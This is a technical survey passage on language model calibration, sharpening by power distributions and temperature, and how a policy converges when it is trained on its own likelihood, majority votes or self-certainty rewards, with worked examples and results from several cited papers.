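If a model always gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 on 100 questions with two possible answers each, and that answer is right on 60 of them, the model is perfectly calibrated. If it samples its answers, it is right 60% of the time on those 60 questions and 40% of the time on the other 40, or 52% overall.

Sharpening the model completely makes it always give its most likely answer, which raises its accuracy to 60% and its confidence to 100%. The table compares the model with a second one that assigns the right answer a probability of 0.51 on every question.

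| Model | Confidence in favourite | Sampled answers right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.60 | 52% | 0 | 0.24 |
| First model, fully sharpened | 1.00 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second model | 0.51 | 51% | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Second model, fully sharpened | 1.00 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The second model is badly calibrated but ranks every pair of answers correctly, so sharpening makes it perfect. The first model has a lower calibration error even though it ranks answers less reliably, and both models have the same Brier score.

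Sharpening also makes the first model's 40 errors permanent. Before sharpening, a group of seven samples on one of those questions would contain a right answer 97% of the time, so a reward from an outside checker could still have reinforced it. Afterwards every sample is wrong, so the checker has no right answer to reward.

If a model's probabilities for all the possible answers are calibrated, sharpening its answers cannot lower its average accuracy. Choosing the most likely answer is right with probability $\max_a p_a$ on average, and sampling is right with probability $\sum_a p_a^2$, which is never larger. This guarantee does not extend to a likelihood reward, which scores strings rather than answers. In the Canberra example, the most likely string gives the less likely answer.

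### Why a power cannot reorder responses

Sharpening whole responses does not change their ranking. The power distribution has one normalising constant per prompt, so the ratio of two responses' probabilities becomes $\big(\pi(y_1\mid x)/\pi(y_2\mid x)\big)^{\alpha}$, which stays above 1 for every positive $\alpha$ if it started above 1. "Sydney." therefore stays ahead of "Canberra." for any positive $\alpha$.

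Lowering the sampling temperature to $1/\alpha$ can change the order, because it renormalises at every token. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof. The probability of a response at the lower temperature is

$$r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\prod_t Z_t(y_{<t})},\qquad Z_t(y_{<t})=\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})^{\alpha}$$

The divisor now depends on the response's own tokens. With $\alpha$ above 1, $Z_t$ is close to 1 where a single token dominates and much smaller where several tokens share the probability. If a response passes through an uncertain step, its likelihood is divided by a smaller number and so rises relative to that of other responses.

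The previous section described a model that opens a solution with A, which leads to one continuation, or with B, which splits evenly between two. With $\alpha=4$, the complete responses have these probabilities:

| Response | Original | Power distribution | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| B, first ending | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| B, second ending | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

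A is the most likely response originally and the least likely at low temperature. Neither operation uses information about which response is correct, so the new order is no more trustworthy than the old one.

Temperature is also the standard tool for repairing calibration. Researchers divide a model's logits by a number fitted on labelled examples. When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, all the options share one normaliser, so they keep their order. The order of confidence across questions can still change. For example, if one question's options have probabilities 0.50, 0.49, 0.005 and 0.005, and another's have 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18, then $\alpha=4$ raises confidence in the first question's top option only to 0.52, but in the second's to 0.93. Recalibration can therefore change a pooled AUROC, but not the within-question ranking that GRPO depends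 on.

### Where calibration comes from

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives a simple reason why next-token training tends to produce calibration. Let $A$ be the set of all texts to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability, $\hat p(A)$ the model's total probability for the set, and $p(A)$ the set's frequency in the training distribution. Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities for these texts by a factor $s$ and renormalise. At $s=1$, the slope of the training loss with respect to $s$ is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$. If $\hat p(A)$ and $p(A)$ differ, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss, and training should already have made that change.

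The argument establishes agreement with the training text. This implies agreement with the truth only to the extent that the text is accurate, and Kalai and colleagues assume that it is.

The paper also proves a result that bears directly on likelihood as a score. It uses a model's likelihood as a classifier, which calls a response valid if its probability exceeds a threshold. When all the training text is valid, the model's rate of generating errors satisfies

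$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ 2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses and $\delta=|\hat p(A)-p(A)|$. Read the other way round, a calibrated model that rarely generates errors must have likelihoods that separate valid responses from errors. This is a real link between calibration and ranking, but the classifier faces an easy test. Its errors come uniformly from all possible errors, and a good model gives most of them almost no probability. A reward has to deal with the errors that the policy actually writes, which are mostly the probable ones.

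For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the inequality implies that calibrated models must make mistakes. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had reached a similar bound for a simpler setting.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether language models are calibrated on the meanings of their answers as well as on tokens. They sampled several responses to each question, used another language model to group them by meaning, and took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. If a model is right only 60% of the time when this share is 70%, lowering the probability of every wording of its most common answer would reduce the training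 loss. But to make that adjustment, the network has to predict, before it writes the first token, how often it will arrive at each answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues expected good calibration from pretrained models that answer in a word or a sentence, but not from models that reason step by step before answering or have further training to follow instructions. Tests on four datasets, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, matched these expectations. Most experiments with likelihood rewards use long mathematical solutions, where even pretrained models aren't reliably calibrated.

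### What post-training changes

Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can worsen calibration. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has a similar effect. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. On AIME 2024, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (The paper defines confidence as the product of all token probabilities, but 0.88 is implausibly high for the product over a full solution, so the figure is probably an average or covers only part of the response.)

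The paper attributes the change to the reward, which is the same for every correct response and no higher when a policy spreads probability among them. Any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, so the paper overstates the effect when it says that, without an entropy term, every optimal policy puts all its probability on one correct response. However, the objective doesn't discourage a policy from doing so.

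In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, which lays out a prompt as turns between a user and an assistant. They tested six pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and ran each tuned model with and without the chat format. The calibration errors below use the probabilities of all four options.

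| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned, no chat format | ECE, tuned, chat format | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
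| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

Tuning raised the calibration error by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy also rose for all six models. Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the right option has the highest probability, so post-training slightly improved the ranking even though it made calibration worse.

### Answers presented as the model's own

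The same researchers then asked the models directly how confident they were, using the probability of "true", a percentage, and words from "very low" to "very high". The tuned models were again worse calibrated than the pretrained ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also varied who appeared to have given the answer, placing the same answer to the same question in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 15.8 percentage points when measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 when expressed as a percentage and 26.8 when expressed in words. They call this ownership bias. It also appeared on grade-school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without listed options. GPT-5.2 showed it on MMLU, with gaps of 7.6 to 22.2 points.

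On MMLU, the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so most of the model's "own" answers were ones it would not have chosen. The bias therefore comes from whether the answer appears in the assistant's turn or the user's, even if the model didn't produce it. In the percentage test, the wording also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer". Although only one of the four options can be correct, the model's average total confidence across them ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and from 135% to 243% when they were in the user's.

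This bias varies between responses, so subtracting the group's mean, as GRPO does, would not fully remove it. It was most visible for a group of wrong answers that got a confidence near zero in the user's turn and up to 60% in the assistant's. Raising the scores of clearly wrong answers narrows the gap between right and wrong, so a method that rewards a model's confidence in its own responses could rank them less reliably. The paper recommends presenting the answer as the user's, which reduces the problem without retraining.

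### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tracked calibration and ranking separately while a model trained on its own answers. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered the same 3,000 trivia questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it for two epochs on all its answers, right or wrong. They tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions and ran the experiment with three random seeds.

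At the start, the model was right on 57.3% of the test questions, with an average confidence of 96.3%. Anything that made it less confident would have improved its ECE, so Sumit and colleagues first calibrated it with a temperature of about 10.5 and kept that temperature fixed. They measured drift as average confidence minus accuracy after the fifth round.

Accuracy fell from 0.573 to 0.567 and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704, while confidence rose by 0.049. Among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, accuracy fell further, from 0.867 to 0.800, or about eight more mistakes in 120 answers. AUROC understates this drop because it gives every pair of answers equal weight, while selection by confidence depends mostly on the top of the ranking.

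Training a model for one step on exact samples from its own distribution changes nothing in expectation, so something else must have sharpened the model. Sumit and colleagues identified two causes. They had trained on each answer twice, and they had sampled with a common setting that discards the least likely tokens, up to 5% of the probability at each sampling step. When one token already had at least 95% of the probability, the model always chose it. This happened at 73% of sampling steps in the first round and 90% after the fifth.

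Under the standard procedure, the entropy of the model's answers shrank to 79.5% of its previous value each round. Sampling without the cut-off raised this to 85.6%, and fitting each answer once raised it to 94.4%. With both changes the entropy stayed flat, though this result comes from only one seed. The paper attributes most of the sharpening to repetition, but some of the effect of fitting each answer once comes from training less. Fitting half the answers twice, which takes as many steps as fitting all of them once, raised the figure to 88.1%.

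The researchers then tried several remedies. Truncated cross-entropy skips tokens the model already predicts with probability above 0.9, and focal loss gives such tokens less weight. An entropy bonus rewards less concentrated predictions. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Training | Drift in confidence | AUROC | Accuracy of most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | – | 0.711 | 0.867 |
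| Standard self-training | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 |
| Half the answers, fitted twice | −0.003 | 0.721 | 0.817 |
| All answers, fitted once | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 |
| Two exact samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 |
| Half the answers replaced by reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 |

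The remedies that kept confidence steady didn't clearly improve AUROC. Focal loss and training on two samples did improve it, but they left the model underconfident. A new temperature largely corrects that, and Sumit and colleagues found one without labels by matching the model's average entropy to that of the calibrated starting model. For focal loss, this lowered the ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, close to the 0.091 they got with labels, and AUROC stayed high at 0.750. The differences in AUROC are small, and with three seeds the researchers couldn't separate the benefit of focal loss from that of training less.

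One further test, the closest to using likelihood as a reward, kept only the more confident half of each round's answers. Confidence rose by 0.046, compared with a fall of 0.003 when a random half was kept. AUROC was about the same, at 0.725 and 0.721 respectively. In this single run, selecting by confidence made the model surer of its answers without noticeably improving its ranking of them.

Other kinds of training can damage the ranking much more. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that acts in household, text-game and shopping simulations. The training rewarded stated confidence that matched the final outcome. Before training, low token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three simulations. Training cut average entropy about sixfold, and entropy's AUROC for predicting success fell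 to 0.399 in the text games and 0.430 in the shopping simulation. Both are below chance, so the policy's token predictions there tended to be more certain in failed attempts than in successful ones. These figures pool different tasks and steps, so they don't show how well entropy ranked attempts at a single task.

### Why grading rewards confident guesses

Kalai and colleagues attribute part of finished models' overconfidence to how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know," so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who optimise for these scores end up with models that guess. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward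 creates the same incentive directly, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

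The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p>t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. The calibrated model with 60 right answers out of 100 should abstain on every question and score 0. After full sharpening its confidence is 100%, so it answers every question and loses 60 points in total.

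A likelihood reward has no such penalty. It favours "I don't know." only when that response is already more probable than the alternatives, however harmful a wrong answer would be.

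## What does a policy converge to when its own likelihood is the reward?

Training applies the reward repeatedly, so a small initial difference in reward between responses can determine the final policy. We can calculate that final policy for a single prompt if the policy can set each response's probability separately. The result depends mainly on whether the scorer stays frozen or updates with the policy, and on the weight of the KL penalty. Real networks share parameters across responses and prompts, which can change the result.

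### Self-training without a reward

In the simplest form of self-training, a model writes some responses and takes one step of next-token training on them. If the samples come from its exact distribution, the expected gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

In the Canberra example, 35% of the samples are "Sydney." Each of these raises that response's logit by an amount proportional to 0.65, and each of the remaining samples lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.35, so the two effects cancel.

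Any particular batch still moves the model at random. If the model repeatedly samples a finite batch of responses and refits itself exactly to that batch, no response gains probability on average. But a response missing from one batch never comes back, so random sampling alone eventually leaves the model certain of a single response. The chance that a given response survives equals its starting probability, which is 35% for "Sydney." and 55% for the three wordings of "Canberra" together.

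Selecting samples by likelihood moves the policy toward its likeliest responses. Huang and colleagues analyse SFT-Sharpening, a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) method that draws several responses to each prompt and trains on the likeliest. With only two draws per prompt, "Sydney." makes up 58% of the training examples, so the expected gradient raises its probability.

### A frozen scorer

Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, and let the reward be its log-likelihood. Without a penalty, the policy maximises

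$$\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

This is a weighted average of fixed numbers, so it is highest when all the weight is on the largest one. The policy with the highest average reward therefore always gives the original model's mode, which is "Sydney." in the example. The starting policy has an average reward of −1.47, and always answering "Sydney." raises it to −1.05. A policy that always answers correctly, using the three wordings of "Canberra" in their original proportions, gets −1.59, which is lower than the starting policy's reward.

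With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ and $\pi_0$ as the reference, the best policy is the reference reweighted by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$. Substituting the log-likelihood for the reward gives

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\Big)=\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Huang and colleagues derive this optimum, and so does *PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It is the power distribution that Karan and Du sampled from, with $\alpha=1+1/\beta$, so a weaker penalty gives a higher power.

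The table applies this to the Canberra example. For comparison, the last column gives the best policy under a majority-vote reward with the same penalty, assuming enough samples for Canberra to win the vote.

| KL weight β | Power α | "Sydney." | "Canberra", all wordings | "I don't know." | "Canberra" with majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 35% | 55% | 10% | 55% |
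| 1 | 2 | 48% | 48% | 4% | 77% |
| 1/3 | 4 | 63% | 37% | 0.4% | 96% |
| 1/9 | 10 | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| Approaching 0 | Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At $\beta=1$ the two answers are exactly tied, because $0.30^2+0.15^2+0.10^2=0.35^2$. At any lower $\beta$ the wrong answer leads. Starting from the same probabilities, the likelihood reward moves the policy toward the wrong answer and the majority vote moves it toward the right one, because only the vote counts the right answer's three wordings together.

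Dividing the log-likelihood by the response's length changes the optimum to $\pi_0(y\mid x)^{1+1/(\beta|y|)}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The exponent depends on length, so training can change how responses rank by probability. Without the penalty, the optimum in the example becomes "The capital is Canberra." When Chen and colleagues trained models on these two rewards, responses collapsed in length with the summed log-likelihood and eventually became repetitive with the averaged one.

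### A live scorer

If the scorer is the current policy, the average reward is

$$\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)=-H(\pi)$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy. The entropy of a deterministic policy is zero, and that of any other policy is positive. Every deterministic policy therefore gets the maximum reward, right or wrong, and the outcome depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

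Differentiating the objective gives two terms:

$$\nabla\sum_y\pi\log\pi=\sum_y(\nabla\pi)\log\pi+\sum_y\nabla\pi$$

The last sum is zero for the same reason as in self-training without a reward, so the expected update is the same whether the gradient passes through the scorer or we treat its scores as constants.

The path is easiest to follow with the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution instead of its parameters. For a softmax policy, *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes the update as multiplying each probability by the exponential of the step size $\eta$ times the action's value, and then renormalising. Here each complete response is a single action and its value is its reward, so

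$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_k(y\mid x)\exp\big(\eta\log\pi_k(y\mid x)\big)=\pi_k(y\mid x)^{1+\eta}$$

Each step multiplies the log-ratio between any two responses by $1+\eta$. After $k$ steps,

$$\log\frac{\pi_k(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_k(y_2\mid x)}=(1+\eta)^k\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}$$

The log-ratios grow exponentially with a live scorer but linearly with a frozen one, because a frozen scorer adds the same amount at each step. After $k$ steps with a frozen scorer, they have grown by a factor of $1+\eta k$. "Sydney." starts ahead of "Canberra." at odds of 7 to 6. With $\eta=0.1$, the odds reach 99 to 1 after 36 steps with a live scorer and 289 with a frozen one.

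Early stopping with a frozen scorer and training with a KL penalty produce the same family of power distributions. Stopping a frozen-scorer run after $k$ steps gives the same policy as training to the optimum with a KL weight of $1/(\eta k)$, so early stopping can replace the penalty.

Ordinary gradient ascent on the logits changes how fast the policy converges, but not which response it converges to. Setting the reward to zero and the entropy weight to −1 in the gradient formula from *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (2024) gives $\pi(y)\,(\log\pi(y)+H)$ for the logit of response $y$. Two responses with equal probability therefore get equal updates. With very small steps, one response's probability would have to equal another's before exceeding it, and the two would then stay equal. The original mode therefore remains the most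 likely response.

A KL penalty is also weaker against a live scorer. With the original model as the reference, the objective becomes

$$-H(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_0)=(\beta-1)H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]$$

With a live scorer and $\beta$ above 1, the optimum is the original model raised to the power $\beta/(\beta-1)$. This power is 2 at $\beta=2$, whereas a frozen scorer gives power 2 at $\beta=1$. With a live scorer at $\beta=1$, the entropy term vanishes and only the unpenalised frozen reward remains, so the optimum is to always answer "Sydney." Below 1, the global optimum is still to always answer "Sydney," but every deterministic policy is a local optimum, so training can get stuck on any of them.

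### He and colleagues' theorem on majority voting

A majority-vote reward is also live, and He and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for it. In each round $k$, the policy writes $N$ responses to one prompt and takes one update on the reward from their votes. Let $p_k$ be the policy's total probability of giving the majority answer. The theorem has two assumptions:

- the majority answer is the same in every round;
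- every update increases $p_k$.

It concludes that $p_k$ converges to 1 geometrically, with $1 - p_k$ shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round. Responses that give the majority answer keep their original relative probabilities, and the probabilities of all other responses go to zero.

The rate comes from a penalty that measures distance from the current policy and starts afresh in every round. If each round reached its optimum exactly, the odds of the majority answer would grow by the same factor each time:

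$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

With $\beta=1$, the probability of "Canberra" would rise from 55% to 77%, then 90%, then 96% over three rounds. If the majority answer were wrong, its probability would rise by the same formula.

The second assumption is too weak for the proof, because a probability can keep rising without approaching 1. The proof actually assumes that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. The rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ holds only if each update covers the whole distance, and smaller updates converge more slowly.

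To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on four mathematics problems, using 1,024 samples per round to reduce noise in the vote. Each problem's majority answer started with 7% to 15% of the samples, had 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 updates, and never changed during training. An answer that starts with a small share of the probability can therefore end up with nearly all of it, as long as every other answer starts with less.

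The result also depends on the moving reference. An appendix to *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on adapting vision-language models to single questions, analyses the same reward with the penalty always measured from the original model. The first exact update then moves the policy as far as the penalty allows, and later rounds don't change it. In the Canberra example with $\beta=1$, "Canberra" would stay at 77% after the first update. When the majority is wrong, the correct answer loses probability only in that update.

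Other proofs don't assume a stable majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already argued that a majority-vote reward drives the most likely answer's probability to 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. Chen and colleagues prove this for any finite set of answers with a single most likely one, using the vote reward averaged over all possible samples. Whenever a less likely answer beats the most likely one in a set of samples, swapping the two answers gives a more probable set in which the most likely one wins. The most likely answer therefore has the highest average reward in every round, and its lead keeps growing. Averaging the reward removes sampling noise, so the theorem doesn't cover actual runs with a few samples per round.

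### When the early leader loses

Sampling noise matters little when one answer is far ahead. *SIMIT* shows that if an answer starts with a probability of at least 75% and each round has 32 samples, it has at least a 98% chance of remaining the most likely answer through ten rounds of exact updates. When the top two answers are closer, a few unusual early samples can put the runner-up ahead, and the reward then widens its lead.

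Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens. If every answer has its own logit and the two leaders start well ahead of the rest, then for small steps

$$\Pr(\text{runner-up wins})\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the leaders' logits, $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an exact tie, each leader wins half the time. Smaller steps average over more votes before the race is decided, so they favour the answer that starts ahead. In an example with ten options and eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30% of simulated runs.

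An update that lowers one answer's logit also changes other answers' logits, because they share the network's parameters. Hwang and colleagues show that this coupling can pull one of the two leading answers down more than the other, so the answer that starts slightly ahead may be less likely to win. They tested this on multiple-choice questions with three language models. Before training, they measured how the answers' logits move together and used this to predict the winners. These predictions were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. A formula that ignored the coupling matched the outcomes only with a step size 12 to 40 times too large. In the longer runs, an answer reached 95% probability on 1,792 questions, and none of those outcomes was later overturned.

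Different prompts can interfere with each other too. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models $N$ problems with two possible answers each, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem $i$ are $z_i=u_i+\lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone and all the problems share $v$, which might represent a general preference for one answer. For a vote among three samples, the average push on the log-odds is

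$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the probability of +. The push is towards whichever answer leads and vanishes at a tie. For a single problem, this agrees with the convergence theorems.

With many problems, each $u_i$ gets only a share $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ collects the signal from all of them. As long as the leading answers have probabilities below about 79%, a small shift in $v$ towards one answer feeds on itself. A larger training set keeps the problems undecided for longer and so gives the shared shift more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems,

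$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\ln\!\big(F^{*}/F(a)\big)}$$

every problem ends up with the same answer. Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial shift, $a$ is the size of the starting log-odds, and $F^{*}\approx0.096$ is the largest value of $F$. In Ding's simulations, this happened once $\lambda^2N\ln(F^{*}/F(a))$ reached about 2.6. If the leading answers start at 62% and $\lambda=0.1$, that takes about 500 problems. Past that point, training can overturn majorities that were correct and would have been stable if each problem had been trained alone.

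### What it costs to reach the mode

The calculations so far assume exact updates over all possible responses, but an algorithm can only learn from the responses it samples. Huang and colleagues ask how many samples it takes to move a model to its own most likely responses. They call a policy $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if, on at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of prompts, it gives the original model's most likely response with probability at least $1-\delta$. (If several responses tie, their probabilities count together.)

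The difficulty depends on how often the original model produces that response, $y^{*}(x)$. The coverage coefficient is

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^{*}(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

For a single prompt, the coefficient is the average number of samples needed to see the mode once, which is 2.9 for "Sydney." If the most likely response has 200 tokens with probability 0.9 each, that number is about 1.4 billion. Because the coefficient is averaged over prompts, one such prompt among a thousand would raise it above a million. A relaxed version of the theory, which accepts responses close to the mode in log-likelihood, needs much less coverage.

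The lower bound applies to algorithms that can only sample responses and read off their likelihoods, with the same number of samples for every prompt. For any $C\geq1$, there is a set of models $\Pi$, with coverage coefficients of at most order $C$, that is hard in the following sense. Suppose an algorithm works for every model in $\Pi$, giving the mode a probability above 1/2 on an average fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of prompts. Its total number of samples $m$ must then satisfy

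$$m\gtrsim\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^{2}\,\big(1+\log(C/\varepsilon)\big)}$$

where $\gtrsim$ leaves out a constant factor. The term $\log|\Pi|$ reflects how many models the algorithm has to tell apart. A probability above 1/2 is a natural target because greedy decoding then finds the mode. At every step, the mode's next token has a conditional probability above 1/2, so no other token can beat it.

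SFT-Sharpening matches this bound up to logarithmic factors when $\delta$ is a constant, if the network can represent the distribution of best-of-N responses. The bound is for the worst case, and Huang and colleagues also find ways to do better. Choosing the number of samples separately for each prompt improves the dependence on $\varepsilon$ from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unfamiliar responses can remove the dependence on coverage, if the set of models is structured enough that what the algorithm learns about some responses carries over to others.

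The guarantees for reinforcement learning also require the most probable response to be more probable than every other response by some margin. "Sydney." is only 17% more probable than "Canberra.", so a frozen likelihood reward would need a KL weight of about 0.035 to raise the probability of "Sydney." to 99%. SFT-Sharpening doesn't need a margin, because it trains on the most likely sample even if another is almost as likely.

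None of these results assumes or shows that the mode is correct. A policy that always answers "Sydney." fully meets the definition of a sharpened model if that is the base model's most likely answer, even if it is wrong.

### Can self-scoring add knowledge?

There is a general objection to all self-scoring methods, which Huang and colleagues raise themselves. The trained policy depends only on the original model, the prompts and random numbers. If the prompts and random numbers carry no information about the correct answers $A$, the data-processing inequality from information theory gives

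$$I(A;\pi_{\mathrm{trained}})\leq I(A;\pi_0)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Self-scoring therefore cannot teach the model a fact that its original probabilities didn't already reflect in some way.

They reply that training can still make existing information easier to use. A large number determines its prime factors, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. Similarly, a model's probabilities determine its most likely response. Computing the likelihood of a given response takes one pass through the network, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast on every instance. A sharpened policy can produce that response in a single attempt, while the original might need thousands of samples.

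Accuracy can rise without any new information. For example, the calibrated model from the previous section went from 52% to 60% accuracy by always giving its most probable answer. The inequality allows this because it limits what one could work out from the model, not how often the model's samples are right.

The reply shows that self-improvement is possible, but whether it happens depends on whether the responses with the highest self-reward are good. In the Canberra example, the likelihood reward and the majority vote use the same information but reach different answers. If Sydney had the higher total probability as well, both rewards would lead to the wrong answer.

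Sharpening can also destroy information. At any finite power $\alpha$, one could in principle recover the original model by raising the sharpened probabilities to the power $1/\alpha$ and renormalising. But once a policy always answers "Sydney.", one can't recover from it the 55% that the original model gave to Canberra.

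## What happened when language models were trained on their own confidence?

In 2025, several research groups trained language models to maximise their own confidence, and reported gains close to those from training on correct answers. Most used mathematics problems and Qwen models. When other groups trained for longer or used other models, accuracy often fell again. Controls with uninformative rewards suggest that part of the early gain had little to do with confidence.

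### Gains without correct answers

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, is GRPO with live self-certainty as the reward and a small KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 MATH training problems without the answers, and compared it with copies trained on either correct answers or majority votes. The table gives percentages.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval | AlpacaEval |
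|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 | 6.9 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 | 6.2 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 7.1 |

Training with majority voting as the reward matched training with correct answers on MATH500, and training with self-certainty came within 2.4 points. Self-certainty did best on the two programming benchmarks, although the model had trained only on mathematics. This transfer to programming depended on the KL penalty. Without it, the LiveCodeBench score was 8.1%, lower than before training, while the MATH500 score was still 59.8%.

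The model trained on self-certainty improved at mathematics very early. After ten updates, it scored 61.8% on MATH500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, slightly above its final results.

Zhao and colleagues got similar results with larger models. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-14B rose from 67.4% to 77.0% when rewarded for self-certainty and to 75.8% when rewarded for correct answers. Outside the Qwen family, rewarding self-certainty raised OLMo-2-7B from 30.2% to 37.2% and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6%. Rewarding correct answers raised them to 37.4% and 49.4%, respectively. The base version of the same Llama model stayed at near-zero accuracy, probably because it couldn't follow the chat format.

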